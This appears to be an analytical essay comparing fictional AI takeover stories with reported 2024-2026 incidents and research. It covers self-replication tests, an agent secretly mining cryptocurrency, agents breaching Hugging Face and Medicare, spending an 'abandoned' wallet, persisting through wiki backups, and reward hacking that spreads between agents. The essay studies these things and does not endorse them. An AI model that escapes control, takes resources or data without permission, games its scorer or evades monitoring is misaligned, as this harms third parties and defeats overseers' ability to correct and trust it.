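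At three in the morning, with nobody watching, HQU's abilities jump. It acquires the idea of itself as an agent in a world, and comes to suspect that it is Clippy, a rogue AI it has read about. It copies itself out of the company, and from here on the story calls it Clippy. Over the following days it breaks into a great many computers, usually because somebody has been careless. The rest of the week goes like this:

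- Friday: Clippy finds a flaw in a new cryptocurrency, creates coins for itself and sells them.
- Saturday: Traders spot the fraud, but Clippy has already cashed out and is buying all the cloud capacity it can get. The currency becomes worthless, and the researcher who started the experiment is among those who lose money.
- Sunday: Clippy has several hundred million dollars and spends it at $50 million an hour. It uses the computers to search for a better plan, and spreads to about a billion devices.
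- Monday: Its copies start rows on social media to distract and discredit the people investigating them. A much larger AI at a national laboratory, LevAIthan, works out what is going on. To keep it safe, its designers split it into many small models whose messages people can read, so it takes most of the day to tell its managers to press the red button. They run it again in case of a false alarm, and Clippy destroys it with hijacked drones.
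- Tuesday: Clippy takes over a secret supercomputer, and most of its devices begin training a far bigger successor.
- Wednesday: A few people connect the thefts and the cloud purchases with the infected devices.
- Thursday: Network operators carry out old emergency plans and much of humanity goes offline. The successor, Clippy2, starts up.
- Friday: Clippy2 equals the best human minds at almost everything. The world is in recession.

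Within a month, Clippy2 has eliminated humanity and is launching the remaining ballistic missiles, apparently to begin spreading to the rest of the universe. The last three headings, for a year, a decade and a century, have no text under them.

The shutdown causes the recession. Large companies that obey the rules disconnect, while many smaller networks stay up and some governments treat the lockdown as an act of war. Overall, the shutdown helps Clippy. This is the outcome Vermeer feared from a global internet shutdown.

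Clippy's cloud purchases arouse no suspicion in the story, but they ought to have caused trouble earlier. At $2 an hour for each AI chip, $50 million an hour would rent 25 million chips, probably far more than the cloud companies had to spare in 2022. Other customers would have been unable to rent any, which is a form of resource starvation.

### Ninety per cent of the compute

By the second Friday, Clippy accounts for 90 per cent of all the compute ever spent on the largest AI training runs. (The claim leaves out all other computing.) Gwern gives enough figures to check this:

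1. HQU ran for a day on 4,096 specialised chips, each worth at least eight ordinary devices. That is about 33,000 device-days.
2. Clippy can spare half of its billion devices for research. Over seven days this comes to 3.5 billion device-days, about 100,000 times as much.
3. LevAIthan used roughly 100 times as much as HQU, so Clippy has used about 1,000 times as much as the largest run before it.

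Under the story's rule for steady growth, if the amount used grows k-fold each period, the latest period accounts for (k − 1)/k of the total. Human use doubled every 18 months, so the last 18 months always accounted for half the total. For a thousandfold jump, the rule gives 99.9 per cent. The figure of 90 per cent would be right if people had already done the equivalent of about 110 runs as large as LevAIthan's. Clippy didn't have the devices until Sunday, but using five days instead of seven would make little difference.

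### An AI that mistakes itself for a character

HQU's training text includes an old web page about an AI called Clippy that behaves well until it is strong enough to do as it likes. HQU notices that Clippy's history resembles its own, and puts the probability that it is Clippy at 0.001 per cent. It then imagines that Clippy would seize the computers that calculate its reward, set the reward as high as possible, and take over the world so that nobody could interfere. The reward would be so large that even a tiny chance of being Clippy seems worth acting on.

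HQU begins to favour the things Clippy would do, notices this, and counts it as evidence that it is Clippy. The probability it gives to being Clippy reaches 0.1 per cent, and the log odds keep rising by one unit an hour. If these are natural logarithms, the probability would pass 50 per cent in about seven hours.

Training has left Clippy seeking reward rather than paperclips, and it gets its plan from the fiction. The plan would work even if it weren't Clippy, since anything that seizes those computers can set its own reward. The mistaken identity works better as a story than as an argument, although researchers have since tested whether fiction about rogue AI affects real models.

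Readers on the forum LessWrong found other gaps. One doubted that training would produce a system that wanted reward, as Alexander Turner does about real models. Another suggested that a machine able to edit its own score could set it to infinity and would then gain nothing by conquering the world. A third wondered why HQU couldn't just as easily decide that it was a well-behaved AI from some other text.

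At one point the narrator insists that Clippy2 isn't conscious and only "fake-plans". Gwern told a reader that this was a joke about people who dismiss AI in such terms. He thought that if a system can do everything a conscious one could, whether it is conscious doesn't matter for safety. Unlike P-1, which has to become conscious before it is dangerous, Clippy needs only a model of itself that improves its predictions.

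### Slow connections, sudden jumps and a bad cryptocurrency

A reader with experience of supercomputers thought it absurd that Clippy could run on scattered cloud machines at even a hundred-thousandth of its original speed. A message takes less than 100 nanoseconds inside a supercomputer but tens of milliseconds between clouds, at least 100,000 times as long. Gwern replied that much of the work, such as playing simulated games, needs little communication. He added that training a small model had been about five times as costly in a project using volunteers' computers, and that waste matters less when the computing is stolen.

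He was right about the games, but moving the model is a bigger problem. HQU takes up 50 terabytes. Sending one copy over a 100-megabit connection would take 46 days, and even a version compressed to 1 per cent of that size would take 11 hours. Machines can each hold part of a model, but then they have to keep exchanging results. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread across three continents, so training over ordinary internet links is possible. But those were well-equipped machines in data centres, and the model was thousands of times smaller than HQU.

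The same reader objected that the plot depends on a sudden jump in ability. The jump has some basis in an effect called grokking, in which small networks learning arithmetic sometimes start to get new sums right long after they have memorised the examples. A concept of oneself is a large step beyond that, and researchers in the story had expected it to need models at least 100 times larger than their biggest. The narrator attributes the jump to luck and unusually favourable settings.

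The cryptocurrency in the story relies on proofs that use floating-point arithmetic, in which a computer rounds numbers to fit. The reader, who worked on such proofs, explained that real ones use whole numbers because floating-point versions would be far too slow. Gwern answered that the mistake was deliberate and that real cryptocurrencies contain ideas just as bad. In the current version of the story, the currency's designers chose the arithmetic to disguise their own back door, a detail that looks like a reply to this complaint. The mistake hardly affects the plot, since the reader agreed that other flaws could have allowed the same theft.

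Other readers were sceptical about what happens after Clippy has the internet, because building new kinds of machine takes factories and workers, and power stations stop if people die. Gwern answered that computers need much less electricity than civilisation as a whole, and that Russia had failed to cut off Ukraine's internet. One critic accepted that Clippy could kill everyone but doubted that it could survive afterwards, since it would have to keep mines, refineries and data centres going with whatever robots already existed. This seems to me the weakest part of the story, and neither of Gwern's answers deals with it.

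The first step, in which an AI escapes its developer's systems, now needs less defending. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that real models have since done this.

### Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for halting the development of superhuman AI. Its middle part is a story about an AI called Sable, which gains computers in four stages, as summarised in the study guide SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*:

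1. Galvanic, the company that made Sable, runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to work on mathematical problems. Sable uses the time to influence its own further training, so that later copies will cooperate with one another.
2. Galvanic's customers run copies on their networks. These steal the file that contains Sable and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 GPUs.
3. Galvanic plans a smaller public model, Sable-mini. Sable secretly substitutes a version of its own, and the public starts using it.
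4. Some months later, Sable causes an epidemic of cancer. People devote every GPU in the world to Sable-mini, because it can design a treatment for each patient.

The 2,000 stolen GPUs would need 67 days to repeat the first night's work, so Sable has good reason to want more of them. It can't simply improve itself, because retraining might change its goals, and it has the same trouble controlling a successor that Galvanic has controlling Sable.

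The disease kills a tenth of humanity within six months, and robots replace the missing workers. Sable chose a disease because it still needs the data centres, the power supply and enough people to run them. About three years after leaving Galvanic, Sable understands itself well enough to improve itself safely. It soon has no use for people, and the heat from its power plants boils the oceans.

Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending as a prediction. They compare the situation to playing chess against a much stronger computer, where you can't foresee the moves but know you will lose. The comparison works better for the last part of the story than for the earlier parts, in which Sable can't yet improve itself and relies on people for electricity. Whether anyone can stop it at that stage depends on the details.

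They have since commented on the story on the book's website. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow course of events so that readers could follow it. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, they concede that the carelessness of Galvanic and everyone else is one of the story's weakest points. A sufficiently cautious company would have shut Sable down at the first warnings, but they expect real companies to be even more careless.

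A video retelling makes Sable more like existing language models. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that this Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies rather than one enormous mind. The retelling also drops Sable's ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which it hides in the book to avoid attention.

### AI 2027

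*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a forecast written as a story. Its AIs hardly need to steal computers, because OpenBrain, the fictional company that develops them, keeps building more. OpenBrain trains Agent-0 with 10<sup>27</sup> operations, 50 times as many as GPT-4 used, and its new data centres can train a model with 10<sup>28</sup>.

In Gwern's story, companies must report any training run above 50,000 petaflop-days, or about 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. GPT-4, which came out a year after the story, would have been at almost five times that limit, and Agent-0 would be at more than 200 times. OpenBrain exceeds the limit in the ordinary course of business, which Clippy can do only by stealing computing power.

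By mid-2027, AI has made OpenBrain's research ten times faster. The company later creates Agent-4, a superhuman researcher with goals that nobody intended. The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain restrains Agent-4 and builds safer successors. In the other, it carries on because China is close behind. Later AIs then win the trust of both governments, run a booming robot economy, and kill people in 2030 once they no longer need them. There is no market crash along the way. The scenario forecast that share prices would rise by about 30 per cent in 2026, with nothing like November's fall in AI shares.

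Critics attacked the statistical model behind the dates, and its developers corrected some errors. In November 2025, Kokotajlo said that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and gave a rough date of 2030. That estimate predates the advances of 2026, so it may not be current.

In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Alexander also put the chance of catastrophe below 25 per cent and their institute's estimate at around 95 to 99 per cent. People who agree that a story of this kind is possible can still disagree widely about how likely it is.

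### Why a capable AI might avoid a crash

| Story | Where the computers come from | What happens to the economy |
|---|---|---|
| *Universal Paperclips* | People allow more as they come to trust the AI | It works until the AI dismantles the Earth |
| *Life 3.0* | Business profits | Share prices sink while most people's lives improve |
| Clippy | Stolen money, then infected devices | A network shutdown causes a recession |
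| Sable | Customers, theft, then every GPU in the world | Industry keeps running through an epidemic |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | The developer's data centres | It booms |

Clippy, the only one of the five that provokes a sudden economic collapse, does so because it is in a hurry. After escaping, it considers hiding for years, which would give it a better chance if nobody has noticed. It decides to move fast because it can't be completely sure of that, "and the rewards are enormous".

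This is poor reasoning. Suppose the slow plan succeeds with probability s if nobody has noticed the escape and fails if somebody has, while the fast plan succeeds with probability f in either case. If d is the chance that somebody has noticed, the fast plan is better only when f is greater than (1 − d) × s. With s at 90 per cent and f at 60 per cent, d would have to be more than one in three, but Clippy is nearly certain that nobody has noticed. The reward is the same under both plans, so its size doesn't affect the choice. The fast plan would make sense only if Clippy were impatient or thought it almost as safe as the slow one.

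People could still find a patient AI and cause a crash themselves by cutting off the networks. The AI can make this less likely by becoming useful first. In Sable's world, once the epidemic has started, nobody can switch off the GPUs without also stopping the cancer treatments.

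## 2024 to 2026: what real AI systems have done with computing resources

A fictional AI takeover has up to five steps: the program seeks more computing power, obtains it, copies itself, keeps running without an owner, and damages an economy. By December 2026, AI models had copied themselves in tests, and AI agents (models that use software and work for long periods without a person directing each action) had broken into other organisations' computers. Nobody has documented an AI that kept running for long without its owner or did damage on the scale described in the novels.

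Tests mostly measure what a model can do when told to. Incidents are better evidence of what it does without being asked, but they are harder to interpret because nobody designed them as experiments.

### Tests of self-copying

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in a large file. To copy itself, a model has to get that file onto another suitable computer and run it there, along with the software that lets it act.

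The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) divided the problem into four stages and tested seven leading models on simulated versions of each. The results in AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) varied a lot by stage:

| Stage | How the models did |
|---|---|
| Obtaining their own weights | Struggled against realistic security |
| Obtaining money or computers | Good at renting cloud computers and sending cryptocurrency, but failed the identity check |
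| Running on a new computer | Struggled to set up a working agent from scratch |
| Keeping access to it | Struggled to set up anything that would last |

On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions, it reached that threshold for nine groups. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time would pass if its attempts were independent. An AI that had really escaped might not get ten attempts, since each failure could alert somebody.

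Success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes these tests as simplified. The institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence of one trying spontaneously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that when models showed such behaviour in the laboratory, they typically failed in basic ways or got caught.

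In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues reported a test of the whole self-replication process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They told an agent to break into another computer, install a model there and get it running. They counted an attempt as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|
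| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The two Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT run on their companies' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. Opus 4.6's 81 per cent success rate is for installing that Qwen model.

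The larger Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of the runs where it didn't refuse, but located the model files in only 26 per cent. The targets were easy to break into, with a single flaw each and no further defences.

The researchers then set up four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave the smaller Qwen model on the first machine one instruction. It copied itself to the second machine, that copy attacked the third, and so on. Making the three copies took 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

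That is about 54 minutes per copy. Suppose every copy keeps attacking new machines, each attempt takes 54 minutes, and a third of attempts succeed. The number of copies would double about every 2.2 hours and reach 75,000, the number of machines Slammer infected, in about 35 hours. This is far slower than Slammer but still alarmingly fast. The calculation also assumes, less realistically, that 75,000 poorly protected machines with the right chips are available and that nobody reacts for a day and a half. The success rate might fall too. For the larger Qwen model, it dropped from 19 per cent to 9 and then 6 per cent as the copies faced different targets.

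Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded the quality of 19 earlier studies. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two relevant studies had conflicting results. Their review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it excludes those that did best in the May 2026 test.

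### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The clearest case of an agent using computing power for its own purpose, without being asked, occurred while a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training ROME, an agent for programming tasks. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations in return for digital money, and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer.

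The task instructions didn't ask for this, and ROME didn't need it to complete its tasks. The mining took GPUs away from training and raised the team's costs, the researchers wrote in a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*. They found out only because the company's firewall flagged strange traffic from the training servers, according to heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training*.

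ROME resembles VIXAL a little, since mining earns money that can pay for more computers. But mining also uses up computing power, and ROME took that power from machines it was already on. The mining may not have been part of any plan to use the money. Hackers often mine cryptocurrency on servers they break into, and a model trained on a lot of text about computers could have learned to do the same.

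### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the events in a technical report the following month:

1. In May, OpenAI accidentally gives some agents in training impossible tasks, such as ones that depend on files they can't download. They start leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplies software packages.
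2. On 26 June, agents in a test of hacking ability take administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raises an alert the next day, but on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop.
3. On 4 July, the agents are so active that the service stops working. OpenAI takes it offline, makes repairs and resumes testing on 7 July.
4. From 8 July, agents find another way through the service and reach the internet.
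5. Between 11 and 13 July, they use login details that people had left exposed online to get into Hugging Face. They run commands on 41 of its production machines and gain administrator-level access to part of its systems.
6. On 19 July, another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connects the activity with the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on the 16th.

The outage on 4 July is a small, real case of resource starvation. The agents were using the service to pass messages and get out, and their heavy use made it fail for everyone, including themselves.

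Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They hoped data at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. Using other people's computers was therefore an instrumental goal for these agents, a means to a better score.

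Survival seems to have mattered less to the agents. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably wreck their own runs, because the results would help the others cheat. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressured them. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, an agent with no chance of a good score has little reason to protect itself, but that doesn't explain why it would help strangers.

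The agents reached systems well beyond OpenAI, but the models still ran on OpenAI's computers. At Hugging Face they left, among other things, a small program that fetched commands and returned the results. Their activity fell sharply as their test runs ended. Unlike Gwern's Clippy, they hadn't set up a copy of themselves elsewhere that could carry on.

On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. P-1's copies in Ryan's novel also inherit what earlier copies learned, but these agents got it from files that nobody had cleared out.

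OpenAI could clean up its own systems because it knew where the models were. It disabled 311 of the storage areas the agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven most of the attack.

### Wallets, wikis and Medicare

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it to finish a task. It had written in its reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Another model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked it, while repeatedly questioning whether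 this was ethical.

Anthropic has had problems similar to OpenAI's. It disclosed in July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

SiliconANGLE reported the case that comes closest to an attempt by AI agents to persist. The agents began writing to a public wiki on 24 May and used some of the pages to work out when their sessions were about to end. When a moderator started deleting the pages in June, backup pages appeared, which protected the agents' notes but not the agents themselves. The editing stopped on 22 June, a day after someone on OpenAI's network began browsing the site.

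The breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, had the largest political effect. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for information about health spending got into a statistics portal without permission. It reached non-public statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*). The Medicare breach was one of at least four breaches of Australian government websites (TimesLIVE, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026).

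Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable, and in November his government accepted every recommendation of the investigation that followed. Companies will have to report such incidents, and a new regulator will be able to impose heavy fines (ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*). OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Australian parliament they would welcome compulsory reporting and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves what to disclose.

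The agents in the wallet and Medicare cases took money or data to finish a job. Neither tried to seize computing resources, and the direct damage was small.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Behaviour can spread among agents without any program copying itself. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which honest code couldn't pass. The rules forbade writing code just to get past the test. In many of the experiments, agents could look at a record of their teammates' submissions.

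Four per cent of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, compared with 94 per cent when it contained a cheat that the system had accepted. An AI reviewer rejected 171 out of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the record (34 per cent) still cheated. Results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

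Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after it started to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent.

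A habit of cheating spreads among the agents in a pattern that looks like an infection, but no program copies itself. A network of 256 agents still has 256 agents at the end, on the same computers. The habit also faded quickly. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, it cheated on the next problem 39 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent without any exposure to cheating. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Deleting the shared record would probably remove most of the trouble, which isn't true of a worm.

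Something similar happened outside Vaid's experiments. One of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematics found a way to change what a theorem's symbols meant, which made an unproved statement trivially true. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

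Redwood Research quotes an agent in the Hugging Face attack that noted the hacking was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." It is less clear how much the agents led one another to cheat in that case. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

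### Limits that the novels skip

A self-expanding AI needs storage for a large file, chips that can run it, a way to pay, and operators who don't notice. Most of the fiction leaves out at least one of these.

The Slammer worm fitted into 404 bytes. The smaller Qwen model has 27 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up 54 GB, over 130 million times as much. Sending that over a 100-megabit connection takes 72 minutes, while a 10-gigabit link between data centres could do it in under a minute. File size is therefore a serious obstacle to spreading through people's homes but not between data centres. The obstacle is also shrinking, because this model did as well as GPT-5.4 in the copying test when refusals are left out. Open models can also be copied without stealing the weights, since anyone can download them. In some of the tests by Air and colleagues, the agent got them from Hugging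 Face.

The same model needs roughly one data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. Storing each weight less precisely could shrink it to about 14 GB, small enough for a good gaming card, but would reduce its quality somewhat. Fire engines and door locks still can't run it, so nothing like Phage is close to existing. However, an agent can control other machines remotely, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

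At $2 an hour for a GPU, one copy of the model costs $48 a day to run. Mining cryptocurrency on the same chip would probably earn less than the rent, so it makes sense only when somebody else pays for the hardware. In 2025, identity checks kept every model that AISI tested out of ordinary finance, although AISI expected better image generators to help models pass. Cryptocurrency can often be used without these checks. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) cites an estimate that up to a million AI agents already use blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments. The estimate is rough, but owners are clearly giving agents money to spend.

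Operators were slow to notice problems. The GPT-5.6 Sol model spent the money from the wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September, at least 67 days later. The Medicare breach took at least 44 days to discover. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). OpenAI has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring, so this limit on its models may be getting stronger. These measures don't affect open models running on other people's computers.

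### Early signs or ordinary faults?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to have similar abilities soon. On this view, the incidents are an early form of what Omohundro and Bostrom described. The agents collected passwords and took over servers without being told to, because it helped with their tasks.

The other reading is that these were familiar faults. OpenAI had set impossible tasks by mistake, given many agents the same login to a shared service, and switched off safeguards that its public models have. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, argued in an essay quoted by Forlini that training had probably rewarded successful cheating, because the scoring program gave credit for any cheating it missed. Vaid's results support this in part. Of 68 agents that worked alone and were given a sentence saying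 that code passing the tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, although they had seen nobody else's work. Of 68 agents that worked in teams with an empty record and weren't given that sentence, only 4 cheated.

The two readings are largely compatible, since a badly designed reward can be how a system comes to treat other people's computers as a means to an end. They differ mainly on whether repairing the faults will be enough. Ordinary faulty software doesn't find a new route when one is closed. The Morris worm could no longer get in through the flaws it used once administrators had patched them, but OpenAI's agents found another route within days of the company closing their first in early July.

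These agents, however, sought access only for particular tasks, and most of what they did stopped when their runs ended. None of them tried to build up a lasting stock of computers the way P-1 does.

In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. This early result suggests that ordinary faults aren't the whole explanation for unsanctioned behaviour, because if they were, the behaviour should become rarer as developers fix them. The simulations don't show how often the model would do the same in ordinary use.

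## 2018 to 2026: the fears these stories express and the effects they have had

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, worked with a Cambridge research centre to find out how people imagine AI and whether it matters. Their 2018 report, *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, lists four extreme fears: that AI might take away people's humanity, make them obsolete, alienate them from one another, or enslave or destroy them.

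Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and paired each fear about intelligent machines with a hope. For example, people hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity, and they hope to stop working but fear becoming redundant. Whether they expect the hope or the fear to come true depends largely on whether they expect to stay in control.

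The 2018 report is a useful guide to what writers have imagined, but it doesn't measure how afraid people are. It draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, concentrates on the English-speaking West and isn't a systematic review. It mentions one large analysis, of over 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control and the loss of it are recurring themes in films about AI. But frightening stories are also easier to sell, because conflict holds people's attention, a perfect world makes a dull plot, and studios like to fund films that resemble earlier hits.

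Later researchers have built on the scheme. *Scary Robots* describes a survey of how far the British public shares these hopes and fears, and *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata* analyses them in terms of gender.

### Five reasons why nobody switches it off

Stories about self-expanding AI seem to belong under the fourth fear, which the Royal Society also calls uprising, though that word doesn't suit them very well. Joe, the faulty household computer in Leinster's story, only wants to work properly, and ELOPe is trying to make a software project succeed. Dihal argues in a lecture that the qualities a machine would need to fulfil our hopes also give it the autonomy to refuse. This argument applies to P-1, which stops obeying Burgess, but a worm can spread out of control without being able to refuse anything.

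Five narrower fears describe these stories better:

- The code outlives its author's control. In *Daemon*, the only person who could call the program off is dead.
- It grows where nobody is looking. In *The Adolescence of P-1*, the program has nearly every computer in the United States before it contacts its creator.
- It moves too fast for people to react. In Gwern's Clippy story, the network operators act on the day Clippy's successor starts up.
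- Everybody depends on the same systems. In *A Logic Named Joe*, the technicians won't shut down the tank because every business office needs it.
- The owners let it run because it pays. In *The Fear Index*, Quarry knows that VIXAL is out of control and has just made him a fortune.

Each of these is a reason nobody switches the program off. In the first three, people can't stop it, or can't do so in time. In the last two, they could try, but they have something to lose. All five can apply to ordinary software.

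### Do these stories distract people from real problems?

The Royal Society report warns that false fears may misdirect public debate toward implausible robots and away from biased decisions by machine-learning systems, the loss of privacy and the robustness of digital infrastructure. Policymakers may also respond to the popular stories by regulating too heavily or writing rules for things that don't need them.

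But some participants in the same report's workshop on earlier technologies thought that fear of nuclear power had been partly helpful, because it encouraged the people working on it to take safety seriously from the start.

The criticism is also aimed mainly at humanoid robots. Stories about self-expanding AI are largely about the robustness of digital infrastructure, which the report itself lists as a neglected problem. The report says that many AI stories concern things that are decades or centuries away. That was reasonable in 2018, but it is harder to say of programs that break into other organisations' computers, since OpenAI's agents did so in 2026.

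The criticism still has some force. A system that wrongly rejects benefit claims can ruin people's lives without crashing anything, but that kind of harm doesn't suit a thriller. Some of what these stories teach is also false, such as the idea that a mind could evolve in a few days, as Phage does. But neither the warning nor the reply is based on measurements of public attention, so it's hard to say how much the stories have distracted people.

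### A film at Camp David

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The Associated Press reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David to relax. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

This is decent evidence that Biden saw the film and that it made an impression on him, but very weak evidence that it led to the order. Reed's remark is consistent with Biden having been worried already, and the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July, the month the film opened. The order's contents also don't resemble the plot. For instance, it required companies to report very large training runs to the government, which would not have helped against the Entity. President Trump revoked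 the order in January 2025.

The anecdote led the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz to publish his notes on the film as *Mission Impossible: Dead Reckoning Part 1 AI Takeaways*. He thought the film was right about one important thing, that governments would try to control a rogue AI when they ought to destroy it. He thought the heroes' plan, which relies on an early version of the Entity's code, was obvious nonsense, and he noticed that nobody in the film suggests shutting down the internet or working together. So a president who learned about AI from this film would have good reason to worry but would not learn a useful way to respond.

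### Citrini's memo from 2028

The effect on markets is easier to examine because share prices are recorded. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". James van Geelen, the firm's founder, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur, wrote it as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500 is 38 per cent below its October 2026 peak. In the preface, they call it "a scenario, not a prediction".

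The collapse works like this:

1. AI agents become good enough to do office work, and companies lay people off.
2. Profits rise at first, and the companies spend the savings on more AI.
3. People who have lost their jobs spend less. Many take worse-paid work, which pushes down wages there too.
4. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue, so they replace more of their staff with AI to protect their profits.

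In the memo, companies can keep buying AI when sales fall because it lowers their total costs. The memo's example is a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by 14 per cent.

The memo's shopping agents go "looking for bigger paperclips", an allusion to Bostrom's machine, but they only find ways around credit card fees. They aren't self-expanding AI, because companies and consumers choose to use more of them. The economy fails because workers lose their incomes, not because software takes over computers. Only the last of the five fears really applies, since each company does what is profitable and together they ruin their own customers.

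### Does the loop have a brake?

The memo describes a loop "with no natural brake". Suppose that every 100 lost jobs reduce spending enough to destroy another k jobs. The first 100 losses then lead to this many in total:

100 ÷ (1 − k/100)

If k is 50, the total is 200. If k is 90, it is 1,000. If k is 100 or more, the losses continue until no jobs of that kind are left. The memo in effect assumes that k is at least 100. It acknowledges the usual objection, that new technology has always created new jobs, but argues that AI will be able to do most of the new jobs too.

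*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, an economics paper from March 2026, models a similar spiral. In its simulations, rapid adoption of AI can reduce demand enough to cause a crisis. The severity of the crisis depends on how quickly new work appears and on what the government does. Redistribution can cancel the effect completely if it is fast and large enough.

Unlike Citrini's memo, the paper also lists findings that would be strong evidence against the crisis if they all held by 2028. Wages in the jobs most exposed to AI would be growing at least as fast as average, and new kinds of work would be appearing at least as quickly as in earlier waves of automation. Prices would be falling by more than wages, and loan defaults wouldn't be rising in the industries most exposed to AI.

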